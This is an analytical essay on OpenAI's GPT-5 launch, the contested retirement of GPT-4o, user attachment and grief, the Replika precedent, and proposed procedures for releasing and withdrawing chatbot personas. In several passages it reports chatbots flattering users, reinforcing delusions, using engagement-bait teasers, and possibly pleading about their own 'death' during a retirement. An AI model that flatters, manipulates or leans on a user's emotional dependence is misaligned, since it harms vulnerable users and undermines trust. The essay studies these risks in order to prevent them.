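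It is not clear how many users a company loses by making its chatbot safer. In October 2025, the month OpenAI improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's code red crisis memo teases new model and ads in ChatGPT* cites a *Times* report that executives thought the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI said it would allow more "personality", and erotica for verified adults. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday.

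ChatGPT then missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It had 1.2 billion by September 2026. Neither figure is strong evidence of how the safer model affected usage, because rivals were improving and OpenAI was changing many other things. An A/B test comparing the safer model with its predecessor would be much better evidence. OpenAI has probably run one, and publishing the result would help smaller companies that fear they can't afford the safer design.

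### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the change came all at once. According to release notes he quoted, old conversations would automatically open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent (Willison, 2025). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

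Many users found GPT-5 cold and protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Part of the disappointment had a technical cause. In a message that Willison reproduced on 8 August, Altman said that the system for choosing between GPT-5's modes had broken the day before, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch usage when deciding for how long.

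By 13 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's pledge to give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. Altman also wanted GPT-5 to feel warmer, though less polarising than GPT-4o. Three days earlier, he had written that the company did not want to reinforce delusions in a user who was "in a mentally fragile state", according to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*.

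The warmer GPT-5 soon followed, with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that the company's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. OpenAI had evidently begun checking for the fault it missed in April, but that check covered only one kind of failure. In October, OpenAI published the results of new tests that it had also run on the default model of 15 August, which probably included the warmer tone:

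| Share of replies that met OpenAI's rules | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis, delusion or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so failures were far less common in ordinary use. The table omits the version of GPT-5 from a week earlier, so it can't show whether the added warmth did any damage. It does show that "no increase in flattery" established little about a model that hundreds of millions of people were using.

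### Fifteen days' notice

GPT-4o stayed for another six months. In September 2025, however, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had announced this kind of routing earlier that month. Such routing is a sensible safeguard if a model handles crises badly, but it meant that users attached to GPT-4o might get replies from a different personality when a conversation was most intimate.

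On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had used feedback about GPT-4o to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and still under a billion at the end of the year, so if OpenAI meant a share of weekly users, 0.1% would be between 500,000 and a million people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the figure covered all users, most of them could not choose GPT-4o, and the share among those who could must have been higher.

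The notice was also short compared with what OpenAI later gave for other models:

| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

So o3, a reasoning model, got six times as much notice as GPT-4o, the model people were mourning. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through the API, which lets them build other software on OpenAI's models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own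 substitutes before the deadline. A home-made version may well lack ChatGPT's crisis classifiers and routing, so a withdrawal can leave the most attached users with less protection than before.

### What people lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had named their chatbot and saw it as an individual no other model could replace. One wished for "a chance to say goodbye". A freelancer who had built a creative business around the model had a different problem that a message of sympathy would not have solved.

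Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were more likely to demand rights, such as a say in the decision (52%, compared with about 15% of other posts), but only 31 posts used such language. Lai suggests that removing people's choice turned private grief into organised protest. The same posts were no more likely than others to express grief, so giving people a choice might calm the protest without easing the grief.

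Wu's larger collection runs to March 2026 and contains 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, classified the posts. Both studies describe people who chose to campaign, and Wu's posts came from just 6,270 accounts. Neither study followed people afterwards to see whether their grief soon faded or whether some of them ended up better off.

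In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times each, and had an automated judge score the replies out of 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
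| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

This is good evidence that a model people find colder can be better at noticing danger, but much weaker evidence that users imagined the coldness. The system prompt told all three models to be warm, which may have hidden the difference people complained about, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller variant of GPT-5, not the main model that replaced GPT-4o. The researchers also used their own product as the judge, and it gave every model nearly the same high score for empathy. Users who miss a particular voice may be missing something other than empathy.

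Replika, a companion app, had a similar experience three years earlier. In February 2023, Italy's data regulator ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. In the following days, users found that their companions no longer responded to sexual advances and sometimes bluntly asked to change the subject. According to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, Luka had not warned them, and they received confirmation a week later through the administrator of a Facebook group. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) noted that Replika had been charging $69.99 a year for a plan that let users make the chatbot their romantic partner, and that 250,000 of its two million users were paying subscribers.

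A moderator of an unofficial Reddit forum posted links to support, including a suicide-prevention community, according to Startup Daily. Volunteers were doing work the company should have planned for. Later research suggests the reaction was foreseeable. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology.

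### A release procedure

A team can take most of what it needs from the April 2025 failure. One named person should decide whether a persona goes out, and that person's bonus should not depend on return visits. Before the A/B test begins, the owner writes down what would stop the release. For a friendlier persona, the conditions might be:

- the new version agrees with false beliefs noticeably more often than the old one, by a margin set in advance
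- any reply in the test set encourages someone to stop medication or hides a risk of suicide
- heavy users chat at least 10% more between midnight and five

The exact thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, but setting them before testing still helps, because once a test has shown a jump in return visits, people can easily find reasons to dismiss a warning sign.

The people who judge tone also need a veto. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over behaviour, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. An unlimited veto would cause its own problems, since some testers dislike any change of style. One solution is a veto that lasts two weeks, during which the objectors have to turn their objection into a test. For example, the objection "it flatters people" is easy to check with a few hundred simulated conversations. If the test finds nothing, the owner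 can release the update and record why.

OpenAI's April update reached everyone in about two days. A slower rollout to 1% of its 500 million weekly users would still have reached five million people, more than enough to notice the flattery. But a slower rollout might not have revealed delusions that take a month to develop, so personality changes should stay at each stage longer than bug fixes do.

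Rolling back a release requires a working older version and someone authorized to restore it, even on a weekend. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A quick rollback is also easier on users, who have had little time to grow attached. A company that builds on another firm's model should use a fixed, dated version where one exists. OpenAI removed its "latest" version of GPT-4o from the API in February 2026, and Wu notes that developers had no dated copy to fall back on.

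### A withdrawal procedure

GPT-4o had been available for 641 days when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. A persona that old needs a slower withdrawal, and ninety days' notice, as OpenAI gave for o3, is a reasonable minimum. The team can close the persona to new users at the start of that period so that nobody else grows attached to it. It might also avoid withdrawing the persona close to a day like Valentine's Day, which was the day after GPT-4o's removal.

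A gradual change should let users move back and forth between the old persona and the new one and choose when to switch for good. Quietly making the old persona slightly less warm each week would be worse than replacing it all at once, because users would notice that something was wrong and have no way to find out what.

Users should be able to export their chats, stored memories and custom instructions in a readable form. This helps a freelancer rebuild a way of working and lets a grieving person keep the conversations. Someone could also paste a month of delusional chat into another company's product, but the conversations belong to the user, and withholding them would deprive everyone else of theirs. OpenAI kept old chats and continued them with newer models. That is convenient for work such as a spreadsheet, but one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".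 Leaving old conversations as they are and starting the new model in a fresh chat would avoid this.

During the notice period, many users will discuss the retirement with the persona being retired. A sycophantic chatbot is badly suited to that conversation because it may agree that the company is killing it. The team should therefore add the retirement date, instructions for exporting chats and details of the replacement to its system prompt. It should also instruct the chatbot not to plead or describe itself as dying, and should test how it answers a user who says they can't live without it. Support staff need a prepared answer for the same message. It would also help if employees didn't talk publicly about the chatbot dying. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote publicly that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and "I hope it dies soon".

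When the persona itself is dangerous, giving users ninety days' notice before withdrawing it prolongs the harm. In that case, the team can immediately route risky conversations to a safer model, tell users plainly that it is doing so, and keep the familiar tone for everything else. If that is not safe enough, the team should withdraw the persona immediately and explain why the same day.

### Promises made and kept

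OpenAI has published more specific commitments on releases than most companies, partly because it has had more to apologise for. Its record is mixed:

| OpenAI's commitment | What is known |
|---|---|
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch (May 2025) | It now tests for emotional reliance and responses to delusions, but GPT-5.6 Sol went out with a worse self-harm score in simulated conversations |
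| Test for sycophancy before release (May 2025) | It reported such a check for the warmer GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Announce even subtle changes (May 2025) | Its release notes now describe small changes of tone, but it removed GPT-4o without notice three months after the promise |
| Give "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again (August 2025) | It gave 15 days |

One of those small changes, in March 2026, reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3's replies. These teasers resemble the hint that kept people chatting longest in the experiment on companion apps' goodbyes, so such patterns can return even when a company is looking for them.

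The first commitment is the hardest to judge from outside, because companies rarely announce launches they have blocked. OpenAI could publish how often its testers objected to a release and how often they prevailed, without describing the products.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so by keeping them the company could bring an old Claude model back. Outsiders can't easily check whether it is keeping them, and the promise does not by itself give users access to a withdrawn model.
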